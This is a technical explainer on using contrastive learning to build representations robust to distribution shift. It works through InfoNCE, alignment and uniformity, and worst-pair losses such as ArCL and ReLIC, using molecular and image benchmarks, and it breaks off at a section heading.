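# Contrastive learning for representations that survive distribution shift, and the risks of augmenting environment features

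## What are environment features, and what does contrastive learning do?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of examples. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training adjusts the network until some pairs have similar representations and others have dissimilar ones. Much of its success has come on unlabelled data, where a program can make a pair by altering one image in two ways. Some researchers now propose it as a remedy for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a classifier that works on one hospital's scans often does worse on another hospital's. These researchers propose that, with the right pairs, the network would keep the features that determine the answer and discard those specific to the hospital.

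### One molecule, two parts

A program can store a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Suppose the task is to predict from the graph whether a molecule is toxic, and the presence of a nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygens) determines the answer. The nitro group is attached to a scaffold, the ring or system of rings at the molecule's core, which in this example has no bearing on toxicity. An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which data were collected, such as a hospital, a drawing style or a family of molecules with a common scaffold. The nitro group is a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The scaffold is an environment feature, which varies with the environment and, by assumption, does not determine the label. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution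 Shift* (Sui, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds its work on graph classification around this distinction.

Real molecules don't divide this cleanly. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph models under distribution shift, that it may be hard in practice to separate the features that determine a label from those that are only correlated with it.

Ordinary training does not favour the nitro group over other features that predict toxicity. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. If most of the toxic molecules in the pool contain one kind of ring, the ring predicts toxicity too, and a network trained with ERM will use this spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a network trained on images of cows in green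 pastures and camels in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by telling pasture from desert, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

They also give an example small enough to solve by hand. A cause $X_1$ produces the label $Y$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ produces a second measurement $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. The rule that holds in every environment is to predict $Y = X_1$, but least squares on both variables puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. Pooling the two environments yields a predictor that relies almost entirely on $X_2$, because $X_2$ is the less noisy signal in the training data. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the predictions are worthless.

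### Two ways for the environment to change

Under covariate shift the inputs change while the label given the input stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

A chemist who trains a model on old molecules and applies it to molecules with newly invented scaffolds faces this kind of shift. Under correlation shift, which Gui and colleagues call concept shift, the association between environment features and labels changes. For example, 90% of the training molecules with a certain ring might be toxic, but only 10% of the test molecules with that ring. The nitro group still determines toxicity in both sets, but the distribution of labels given the scaffold has changed. Gui and colleagues point out that this shift can't occur on its own, because changing how often molecules with the ring are toxic also changes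 how often the ring and nitro group occur together, and therefore changes $P(X)$.

In the graph literature, Sui and colleagues write covariate shift differently in their main text, with $P(G \mid Y)$ fixed and $P(G)$ changing, where $G$ is the graph. By the law of total probability, $P(G) = \sum_y P(G \mid y)P(y)$, so if every $P(G \mid y)$ is fixed, $P(G)$ can change only if the label proportions $P(y)$ change. That would describe a test set with more toxic molecules but the same scaffolds within each class. Their appendix gives the standard definition, which fixes the distribution of the label given the input, and their experiments fit that definition.

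They also propose a measure of covariate shift, defined as half the integral of $|P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{test}}|$ over only the graphs to which one of the two distributions gives zero probability. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and scaffolds that occur in both distributions add nothing to it, even if their proportions differ. For the original training and test sets of four graph benchmarks, the estimates lie between 0.42 and 0.56, so a good part of the test data is of a kind missing from the training data.

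The distinction between correlation shift and covariate shift matters because a method that helps with one can fail on the other. Gui and colleagues tested DIR, which tries to isolate the part of a graph that determines its label and combine it with the rest of other graphs. On molecules split by size, DIR scored 72.6 against 63.3 for ERM under correlation shift, but 57.1 against 59.9 under covariate shift. (The score is the area under the ROC curve times 100, so random guessing scores 50.) They attribute this to DIR reshuffling the parts it already has, which weakens a spurious correlation but creates no new environment.

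Problems also differ in what data the learner can use before testing. In domain generalisation, the learner trains on some domains and is tested on another from which it has seen no data. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled examples from the target domain. For instance, the chemist already has the molecules with new scaffolds but doesn't know their toxicity. This second problem is easier because the learner can use those molecules in its contrastive pairs. In *ArCL*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) distinguish their setting, where the encoder trains without target data, from earlier theory on contrastive learning for adaptation.

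### The loss, computed once

Contrastive learning can make pairs without labels by using augmentation, which transforms an example without changing what its label would be. Each augmented version is called a view. The loss pulls together the representations of two views of the same example, called a positive pair, and usually pushes apart those of views of different examples, called negative pairs. SimCLR, an image method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), makes two views of each image in a batch of $N$ by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For each positive pair, the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives, which gives 16,382 negatives for a batch of 8,192 images.

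The most common loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced under that name. It treats training as a multiple-choice question: given one view, the anchor, pick its partner out of a line-up of one positive and several negatives. In the form that SimCLR uses, with $s$ for the similarity of two representations (the cosine of the angle between them) and $\tau$ for a positive constant called the temperature,

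$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{s_{k}/\tau}},$$

where $s_+$ belongs to the positive pair and the sum runs over the negatives. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

In this example, the anchor is a toxic molecule, and the positive is a view of it that keeps the nitro group intact but alters the scaffold. Three other molecules are the negatives. The similarities below are invented.

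| Compared with the anchor | Similarity $s$ | $e^{s/\tau}$ at $\tau = 0.5$ | $e^{s/\tau}$ at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: same nitro group, altered scaffold | 0.8 | 4.95 | 2,981 |
| Negative: same scaffold, no nitro group | 0.6 | 3.32 | 403 |
| Negative: unrelated molecule | 0.1 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| Negative: unrelated molecule | −0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 10.04 | 3,387 |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the model gives the positive a probability of 4.95/10.04, or 0.49, and the loss is $-\log 0.49 \approx 0.71$ (natural logarithm). At $\tau = 0.1$ the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The representations are identical in the two columns, so the smaller loss does not mean the model is better. The temperature changes how training divides its push among the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss and find that the push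 on each negative is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, and that these pushes add up to the pull on the positive. Here the molecule with the same scaffold receives 65% of the total push at the higher temperature and 99% at the lower one.

In this example that strong push helps, because separating two molecules that share a scaffold forces the network to use features other than the scaffold. But the nearest negative could just as well have been another molecule with a nitro group, and without labels the loss would push it away equally hard. Wang and Liu describe this tradeoff. A low temperature spreads the representations out and makes examples easier to tell apart, but it also breaks up groups that belong together. In the limit $\tau \to 0$ only the nearest negative counts, and a model trained on that limit learned nothing useful. With $\tau \to \infty$ every negative gets the same push, and results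 fell well behind those of the ordinary loss until Wang and Liu explicitly selected the hard negatives. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the effect of temperature when labels form a hierarchy, with a low temperature to separate the fine classes and a higher one for the broad classes above them.

### Alignment, and a guard against collapse

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits in two. At $\tau = 0.5$ the example reads

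$$0.71 \approx -\frac{0.8}{0.5} + \log 10.04 = -1.60 + 2.31.$$

The first part depends only on the positive pair. SimCLR and most related methods use representations of length 1. The squared distance between two such representations is $2 - 2s$, where $s$ is their similarity, so raising the similarity lowers the distance. For example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a squared distance of 0.4. The alignment loss is this squared distance averaged over positive pairs.

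A network can reduce the alignment loss to zero by mapping every molecule to the same point, but the resulting representation contains no information about the molecules. The second part penalizes this collapse. In the example, all four similarities would equal 1, so the model would give each of the four candidates the same probability. The loss would then be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ at any temperature, about twice the 0.71 above. Zhao and colleagues write contrastive losses in general as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, where the second term is whatever a given method uses to prevent collapse and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

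Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, prove what the two parts of InfoNCE amount to when the number of negatives grows without limit. After subtraction of a constant that depends only on that number, the loss tends to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\right]\right],$$

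where $f$ is the network, $(x,y)$ a positive pair and $x^-$ a random example. The first term is lowest when the members of every positive pair coincide. The second is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, if any network can achieve that. On a finite dataset no network can satisfy both perfectly, because all the views of one example would have to share a point and there are only finitely many examples.

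Alignment removes what differs between two views of an example. The term that spreads representations evenly keeps examples distinguishable, so it rewards encoding any feature that helps tell them apart. A molecule's scaffold, which is an environment feature, does that very well. If both views of a molecule have the same scaffold, alignment does not discourage the network from encoding it, and the spreading term encourages it.

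### The hope, and its two assumptions

If two views differ only in their environment features, a network that gives them the same representation cannot be using those features, so the hope is that a classifier built on the representation will survive a change of environment. The formal goal is what Arjovsky and colleagues call an invariant representation, one on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. The distribution of an invariant representation can still differ across environments. In their hand-solved example, the good variable $X_1$ has a different spread in each environment, so a method that required equal distributions would discard it.

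In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) express this hope in causal terms. They assume that content and style together generate an image, that only content matters to the task, and that the two are independent. Under these assumptions, intervening to change the style does not change the distribution of the label given the content. Since the style of a photograph can't be changed directly, they use augmentations such as rotation and greyscaling in place of the intervention. The independence assumption is somewhat doubtful here, because the animal and the background are correlated in the cow and camel photographs. An augmentation could break that correlation by replacing the background, but not by only dimming it.

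The first assumption is that the views change all the relevant environment features. Cropping in SimCLR does not meet this assumption, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues show that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart, so a network may match crops by colour and learn little about objects. When they strengthened the colour distortion from one eighth of its default to the full setting, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned representation rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same change slightly reduced the accuracy of networks trained with labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%.

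Speech gives a starker example. Van den Oord and colleagues formed positive pairs from earlier and later moments of the same recording, which have the same speaker. A linear classifier on the resulting representation identified the speaker from 251 people with 97.4% accuracy, and the speech sound from 41 options with 64.6% accuracy. These results are a success for a general-purpose representation, but for someone who wants to recognise words from new speakers, the voice is an environment feature that the representation retained.

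The second assumption is that the views change nothing stable. Deleting bonds at random from a toxic molecule will sometimes break up the nitro group that makes it toxic, and alignment then trains the network to ignore that group. The two assumptions conflict, because stronger augmentation changes more of the environment features but is also more likely to change the stable ones. Adversarial augmentation of graphs, in which a second optimiser picks the alterations that raise the model's loss, makes this conflict worse. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that when content and style are unknown, the designer's choice of augmentations implicitly defines which is which, and that no fixed set can produce every style. Even views that satisfied both assumptions might not be enough, because alignment is an average and can hide a large failure in a rare environment.

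### The datasets

The experiments often use two image collections, PACS and Office-Home. PACS has more than 9,000 images in seven categories and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and Office-Home has 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains (art, clipart, product and real-world) (*Dynamic Domain Generalization*, 2022). The usual test holds out one domain. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Comparisons between results need to account for who chose the settings and on what data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), ERM reached 77.9% on the held-out cartoons of PACS when the settings were chosen on the training domains, and 82.8% when they were chosen on cartoons.

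The graph datasets come mostly from the benchmark of Gui and colleagues:

- **Motif** is synthetic. Each graph joins a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane), which alone fixes the label, to a larger base graph, which is the environment feature.
- **Coloured MNIST graphs** are handwritten digits converted to graphs, with colour as the environment feature.
- **Scaffold splits** of molecules put different scaffolds in the training and test sets. One common task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication.
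- **Size splits** do the same with the number of atoms.

The table shows the scores Gui and colleagues report for ERM under covariate shift, with average sizes from Sui and colleagues. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the HIV molecules, where they are areas under the ROC curve.

| Split | Training environments | Test environment | Score, familiar environments | Score, new environment |
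|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | Wheel, tree, ladder | Path | 92.6 | 68.7 |
| Motif, size | Small (17 nodes on average) | Large (87) | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| Coloured MNIST graphs | Five colours | One new colour | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| HIV molecules, scaffold | One set of scaffolds | Other scaffolds | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| HIV molecules, size | Larger (28 atoms) | Smaller (12) | 83.7 | 59.9 |

The size splits go from small training graphs to large test graphs in Motif and from large to small in the molecular datasets, so a method that helps on one may not help on the other. The synthetic rows are also cleaner evidence than the molecular ones. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that the benchmark's two kinds of shift can be created properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones. Motif is built so that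 the base graph is irrelevant to the label, whereas for real molecules the scaffold's irrelevance is a working assumption among chemists. A method that fails on a scaffold split may therefore have discarded information relevant to the label.

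## Does agreement between augmented views make a representation invariant?

Agreement between augmented views makes a representation invariant if the agreement is exact and the augmentations change every environment feature. In practice, training only makes the average disagreement small, and the average can be small even when the representation fails completely on a rare kind of view. Between 2020 and 2025, several groups worked out what a small average disagreement, or alignment loss, guarantees, and two of them proposed stricter losses.

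### From agreeing views to separate classes

The alignment loss compares views of the same image, so on its own it does not bring images of two different cats together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a network maps all views of an image to a single point and scatters the points of different images at random over the sphere. Alignment is perfect and the points cover the sphere evenly, so InfoNCE is at its minimum. Yet two cats are no closer than a cat and a lorry, and with $K$ equally common classes the accuracy is about $1/K$, which is chance.

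Overlapping views prevent this. Random cropping can turn photographs of two different cars into almost the same picture of a tyre. Alignment pulls each car towards its own tyre, and so pulls the two cars towards each other. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, had already built a measure on this idea. They take the distance between two images to be the smallest distance between any view of one and any view of the other. A set of augmentations is a $(\sigma,\delta)$-augmentation if, in every class, at least a share $\sigma$ of the images lie within $\delta$ of one another. When the class centres are far enough apart, a classifier that picks the nearest centre has an error of at most

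$$(1-\sigma) + R_\varepsilon,$$

where $R_\varepsilon$ is the probability that an image has two views whose representations are more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

More varied augmentation produces more overlap. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, SimCLR reached 89.8% accuracy with five kinds of transformation and 62.7% with cropping alone in one set of experiments. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these figures reflect how well the classes separate and don't measure performance under distribution shift.

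Zhang and colleagues treat the overlaps as a graph, with an edge between any two images that share a view. If the images of a class form a connected graph, alignment pulls the whole class together along the edges, even when most pairs of images share nothing. After both losses have been put on a common scale, the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

$$2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

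Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the representations of a positive pair, $D$ is the largest radius of a class's graph, $\alpha$ is the share of positive pairs whose two views have different labels, and $M$ is the number of negatives. The term in $M$ is only 0.02 with 16,382 negatives, but the term in $\alpha$ is 0.4 if 1% of positive pairs have mismatched labels. An augmentation that occasionally destroys a stable feature therefore weakens the guarantee far more than having too few negatives does.

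They also trained on CIFAR-10 with crops of different sizes. When each crop kept at least 99% of the image, there was almost no overlap and accuracy was 25%. With crops of 8% to 100%, accuracy was 75%, and 96.4% of the edges joined images of the same class. With crops of 1% to 3%, accuracy was 29%, because a few pixels of a cat look much like a few pixels of a lorry, and 87.6% of the edges joined images of different classes.

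For a representation to survive distribution shift, the overlaps between views must also connect examples from different environments. Two toxic molecules with different scaffolds share a view only if some augmentation makes their scaffolds look alike. If none does, the graph of toxic molecules splits into a separate component for each scaffold family, with no edges between components through which alignment could make their representations similar. Molecules with a newly invented scaffold are not in the graph, so the bound does not cover them.

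### Error on the augmented distribution

In 2023 Zhao and colleagues carried the $(\sigma,\delta)$ measure over to covariate shift. They treat each transformation $A$ as creating a domain $\mathcal{D}_A$, namely the training data after $A$ has acted on all of it. Mixing these domains in the proportions $\pi$ in which training samples the transformations gives the augmented distribution $\mathcal{D}_\pi$. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the error of the best linear classifier on that distribution:

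$$\mathcal{R}(f;\mathcal{D}_\pi) \le \frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{1/4} + \tau(\sigma,\delta)\right).$$

The constant $c$ is fixed, $\tau$ shrinks as the views within a class overlap more, and $\gamma$, which must be positive, is larger when the class centres are nearly perpendicular to each other. Because the bound depends on the fourth root of the alignment loss, it falls slowly as the loss falls. An alignment loss of 0.0001 contributes 0.1, and halving that contribution requires a loss 16 times smaller.

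The theorem concerns the augmented distribution $\mathcal{D}_\pi$, not the original data, which is why augmentation matters so much for transfer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a network trained on grey digits with random colouring and then applied to red digits. The red digits are far from the grey ones, but they belong to the augmented distribution, so the representation should work on them. For a target outside the augmented distribution, the argument depends on how close the target is to it.

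A classifier's error can be high even on a target domain included in $\mathcal{D}_\pi$. The error on $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is a weighted average of the errors on its domains, so the error on one domain can be as large as the average error divided by that domain's weight. If red is one of ten equally likely colours, the error on red digits is at most ten times the average. If only one view in a thousand is red, a classifier with an average error of 0.1% could get every red digit wrong.

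### A tiny loss and a failing domain

Proposition 4.1 of the same paper gives a similar result for the alignment loss itself. The data have two independent standard normal variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The label is 1 if $X_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, so $X_1$ is the stable feature. The augmentation leaves $X_1$ unchanged and multiplies $X_2$ by a standard normal random number $\theta$. Multiplying $X_2$ by a fixed number $c$ gives the domain $\mathcal{D}_c$. The sign of $X_1$ would be a perfect representation in every domain.

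Now take a representation that uses the sign of $X_1$ only while $X_2$ stays within a cut-off $t$:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(x_1) & \text{if } |x_2| \le t,\\ +1 & \text{if } |x_2| > t. \end{cases}$$

Two views of one example are $(X_1,\theta_1X_2)$ and $(X_1,\theta_2X_2)$. Their representations differ only if $X_1$ is negative and exactly one of the two views lies beyond the cut-off. In that case one representation is $+1$ and the other $-1$, and the squared distance is 4. Since $X_1$ is negative half the time,

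$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot P(\text{exactly one view beyond } t) \le 4\,P(|\theta X_2| > t).$$

For $t=5$ the probability on the right is about 0.0022, so the loss is below 0.009. For $t=10$ the loss is below 0.00005. A representation that assigned $+1$ and $-1$ by coin toss would have a loss of 2.

In the domain $\mathcal{D}_c$, a share $P(|X_2| > t/|c|)$ of the examples lies beyond the cut-off. All of these have the representation $+1$, although half of them have the label 0, so the error is half that share. For $t=5$:

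| Multiplier $c$ | Examples beyond the cut-off | Error of the best classifier | Chance of drawing a multiplier at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006% | 0.00003% | 32% |
| 5 | 32% | 16% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | practically zero |

Training a new classifier in the failing domain does not help, because the representation no longer contains the label. Raising $t$ can make the alignment loss arbitrarily small, but the domain with $c = 10t$ still has an error of 46%.

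Zhao and colleagues prove the proposition with a different representation, $f = x_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2}x_2$. Its alignment loss is $\varepsilon/2$, and it makes no errors at $c=0$. At $c = 2/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, it equals $X_1$ plus an independent variable of the same size, and its sign is wrong a quarter of the time.

Both constructions place the failure where normal noise almost never reaches. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the failing multiplier in the original proof is 20, a value nobody would draw during a training run. So the proposition shows that in principle a small average does not imply invariance, but it does not show that ordinary image augmentations hide failures of this kind.

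Huang and colleagues found conditions under which the average alignment loss does limit $R_\varepsilon$, the share of images with badly aligned views. If the augmentation's parameters stay within fixed limits, training samples them uniformly, and neither the views nor the representation can change abruptly, then $R_\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}$. But with one discrete transformation, both rates of change at most 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the constant is about 860 for one continuous parameter and about 3 billion for four. Even with one parameter, the alignment loss would have to fall to about $10^{-8}$ before the theorem guaranteed that fewer than 10% of images have badly aligned views.

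### What exact agreement recovers

This difficulty goes away when the loss is exactly zero. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied that ideal case in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assumed that a smooth, invertible process generates each image from content and style variables, and that augmentation leaves the content unchanged but has some chance of changing each style variable. In their setup, style can depend on content, as when cows tend to appear in pastures, whereas Mitrovic and colleagues had assumed that the two are independent.

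They then considered a representation with as many dimensions as there are content variables, trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(f(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are a positive pair and the entropy $H$ is largest when the representations fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE with very many negatives has the same two ingredients, as Wang and Isola had found. von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the minimiser is an invertible function of the content alone. Perfect alignment removes every trace of style that isn't implied by the content, and the entropy term stops the network from discarding content to achieve it.

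The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which can include features that vary under distribution shift. If no augmentation alters a molecule's scaffold, the theorem guarantees that the representation keeps the scaffold. Even after style is removed, the representation can still help predict it when style depends on content. For example, a representation that identifies a cow still allows a good guess that the background is pasture. The proof assumes unlimited data and an exactly minimized loss, so it does not contradict the example with the cut-off, where the loss is small but positive.

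### Two stricter losses

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to align the worst pair of views of each example instead of the average pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\sup_{A,A'}\,\|f(A(X)) - f(A'(X))\|^2.$$

In the cut-off example, any nonzero $X_2$ crosses the cut-off if the multiplier is large enough. Every example with negative $X_1$ therefore has a pair of views at squared distance 4, and the worst-pair loss is 2 for every $t$, however small the average loss becomes.

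Theorem 5.1 connects this loss to invariance. Take one linear classifier $h$ and compare its squared errors on two views of the same example. A difference of squares $a^2-b^2$ equals $(a-b)(a+b)$. The factor $a+b$ is bounded, and $a-b$ is at most the size of $h$ times the distance between the two representations. With $r_A$ for the average squared error of $h$ on the domain $\mathcal{D}_A$, averaging over examples gives

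$$|r_A - r_{A'}| \le c\,\|h\|\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(f)}.$$

The printed theorem uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$, but the proof supports only a bound with $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}}$. The difference matters when the loss is small, since a loss of 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the bound instead of 0.01. With either version, as the loss goes to zero, the best classifier for one augmented domain becomes nearly the best for all the others. This is an approximate form of the invariance that Arjovsky and colleagues defined. Errors may be equal across domains but still high, so the method keeps the usual term against collapse.

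The ArCL algorithm cannot search over infinitely many augmentations, so it draws $m$ for each image, computes the $m$ representations, and takes the two with the lowest cosine similarity as the positive pair. The negatives and the update follow SimCLR. With eight views, ArCL picks the least similar of 28 pairs, and the network processes eight views of each image instead of two.

How well a sample stands in for the full search depends on the number of continuous parameters, $d$. Their Theorem 5.2 bounds the resulting error by

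$$L L_A\left(\frac{\log(2n/\eta)}{c_\pi m}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $\eta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails, and $c_\pi$ the lowest density with which training samples any setting of the parameters. $L$ and $L_A$ limit how fast the representation changes with the input and the view changes with the parameters. The exponent comes from geometry. Random points fill a line quickly and a space of many dimensions very slowly, so the sample may contain nothing near the worst setting. Halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many views.

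Colour distortion alone has four parameters: brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 290 views with one parameter and about 716,000 with four, assuming 50,000 images, a failure probability of 5%, uniform sampling from a ball and both rates equal to 1. The experiments used between two and eight views, so this theorem does not explain any gains from ArCL at that scale.

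In 2020, Mitrovic and colleagues tried another way of strengthening agreement. Their method, ReLIC, computes the probabilities that InfoNCE gives to the candidates under two different pairs of augmentations. It then adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero only if they are identical.

The toxic molecule example, with its invented similarities, shows what the penalty adds. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gave the positive a probability of 0.49, the molecule with the same scaffold 0.33, and the two unrelated molecules 0.12 and 0.05. If a second pair of augmentations disguises the anchor's scaffold, the probabilities might become 0.49, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.33, in the same order. InfoNCE is 0.71 in both cases because the positive's probability has not changed. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.50, so ReLIC penalises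 the network for letting the scaffold affect which negatives look similar to the anchor.

They also proved that invariance on a fine-grained task carries over to coarser ones. If a representation supports the same predictions under every style when the task is to tell each image from every other, it also does so when the task is to tell cats from dogs. But the proof assumes invariance under all changes of style, and training can enforce it only for the augmentations used.

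### Testing the stricter losses

Zhao and colleagues added ArCL to SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and to MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a store of earlier negatives, on ImageNet. With a batch size of 512 and eight views, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.81% to 90.84%. On nine smaller image datasets, the average accuracy of a linear classifier on the ImageNet representation rose from 72.49% to 74.35% with four views, but accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 70.68% to 69.80%. Training ordinary MoCo for 50 more epochs gave an average of 72.21% on the nine datasets, so longer training does not explain the gain there.

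A method that draws more views also trains on more augmented data, which could explain the improvement. To control for this, a second experiment used the same number of views but averaged the similarity over all pairs.

| Test | Ordinary pairs | Average over views | Worst pair | Views in the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unmodified | 88.81 | 89.97 | 90.20 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, mean of five modified versions | 88.16 | 88.21 | 89.60 | 4 |
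| Nine datasets, from ImageNet | 72.49 | 72.84 | 74.21 | 3 |
| ImageNet itself | 70.68 | 71.37 | 69.80 | 3 |
| Stacked digits and objects | 85.6 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 6 |

On unmodified CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from having more views. On the modified versions, averaging over more views barely helps, while choosing the worst pair adds about 1.4 points. On ImageNet, the averaged loss improves accuracy on the training distribution, while the worst-pair loss reduces it, apparently in exchange for better transfer.

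The stacked images come closest here to a correlation shift. Each has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a plane. During contrastive training, each digit always appears with the same type of object. The linear classifier is then trained and tested on randomly paired images, with the object as the label, so a network that encoded only the digit would score 50%.

These results are good evidence that the worst pair matters, but weaker evidence of invariance. In every test, the classifier was trained on labelled examples from the target data. This checks whether the representation still contains useful features, which it can do without being invariant. Theorem 5.1 concerns a single classifier used unchanged across domains, which none of these experiments tested. The modified versions of CIFAR-10 were also made with the same transformations the network had already been trained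 on (greyscaling, cropping, flipping and colour distortion).

The ReLIC experiments came closer to the real problem, because Mitrovic and colleagues trained both the representation and the classifier on clean ImageNet photographs and changed only the test images. On ImageNet-R, which has other renditions of the same classes, the error was 81.7% for SimCLR, 77.4% for ReLIC and 77.0% for BYOL, which aligns views without using negatives. It was 76.2% for ReLIC with the same kind of network as BYOL, and 63.9% for a network trained with labels. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and other corruptions, the mean corruption error was 87.5 for SimCLR, 76.4 for ReLIC and 76.7 for the network trained with labels. The penalty greatly reduced the error on corrupted images compared with SimCLR, but on new renditions every method without labels was at least 12 points worse than the network trained with labels.

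### Targets that no augmentation produces

A sketch is not a cropped and recoloured photograph, and the guarantees for ArCL do not extend to it. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, look for a bound that does not depend on which transformation caused the shift. They measure the shift inside the representation, as the distance between a class's average in the training data and its average in the target data. If no average moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the representations have length at most $R$, and the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, then the shift adds at most $2RL\varepsilon$ to the bound on the classification loss. For representations of length 1 and the logistic loss, that is $2\varepsilon$. (The printed inequality subtracts this amount, which would mean that larger shifts improve the guarantee. Their discussion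 treats it as a cost.)

The proof covers less than this suggests, because its examples still come from the training distribution and only the class averages that the classifier uses have moved. Two classes in the target data could spread until they overlap while their averages stayed the same, and the bound would not change.

Their experiments do use shifted examples. They trained a network contrastively on CIFAR-10, built a classifier from the class averages of the clean images, and applied it unchanged to 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class averages moved further from their clean positions. The relation also held when they replaced the classes in the clean data with clusters found without labels. They report the same pattern across the four domains of PACS.

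Computing the shift requires labelled examples from the target, so in domain generalisation it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one. The bound also does not relate the size of the shift to the alignment loss. A network might represent every crop and recolouring of a photographed dog almost identically, yet represent sketches of dogs very differently.

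## Which examples should be pulled together, and which pushed apart?

The loss rewards encoding any feature that the two views share and the negatives lack, as with the molecule's scaffold, so the choice of pairs determines which features the representation contains. Two crops of a cow in a pasture usually both contain grass. If most other photographs in the batch show sand, the grass is enough to match the two crops.

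Suppose a dataset has four photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The anchor is a view of the cow on grass, the positive is a second view of the same photograph, and the negatives are one view of each of the others. If an encoder records only the background, two images have a similarity of 1 when their backgrounds match and −1 when they don't, and the InfoNCE loss at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.71. An encoder that records only the species has the same loss. If an encoder weights both features equally, images that share only one of them have a similarity of 0, and the loss falls to 0.25. Encoding only the animal therefore gives no lower a loss than encoding only the background, and encoding both gives the lowest loss of the three.

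Real batches are usually less balanced. In a batch of two cows on grass and two camels on sand, all three encoders have a loss of 0.71, so an encoder that ignores the animals does as well as the others.

### Batches in which the background gives no clue

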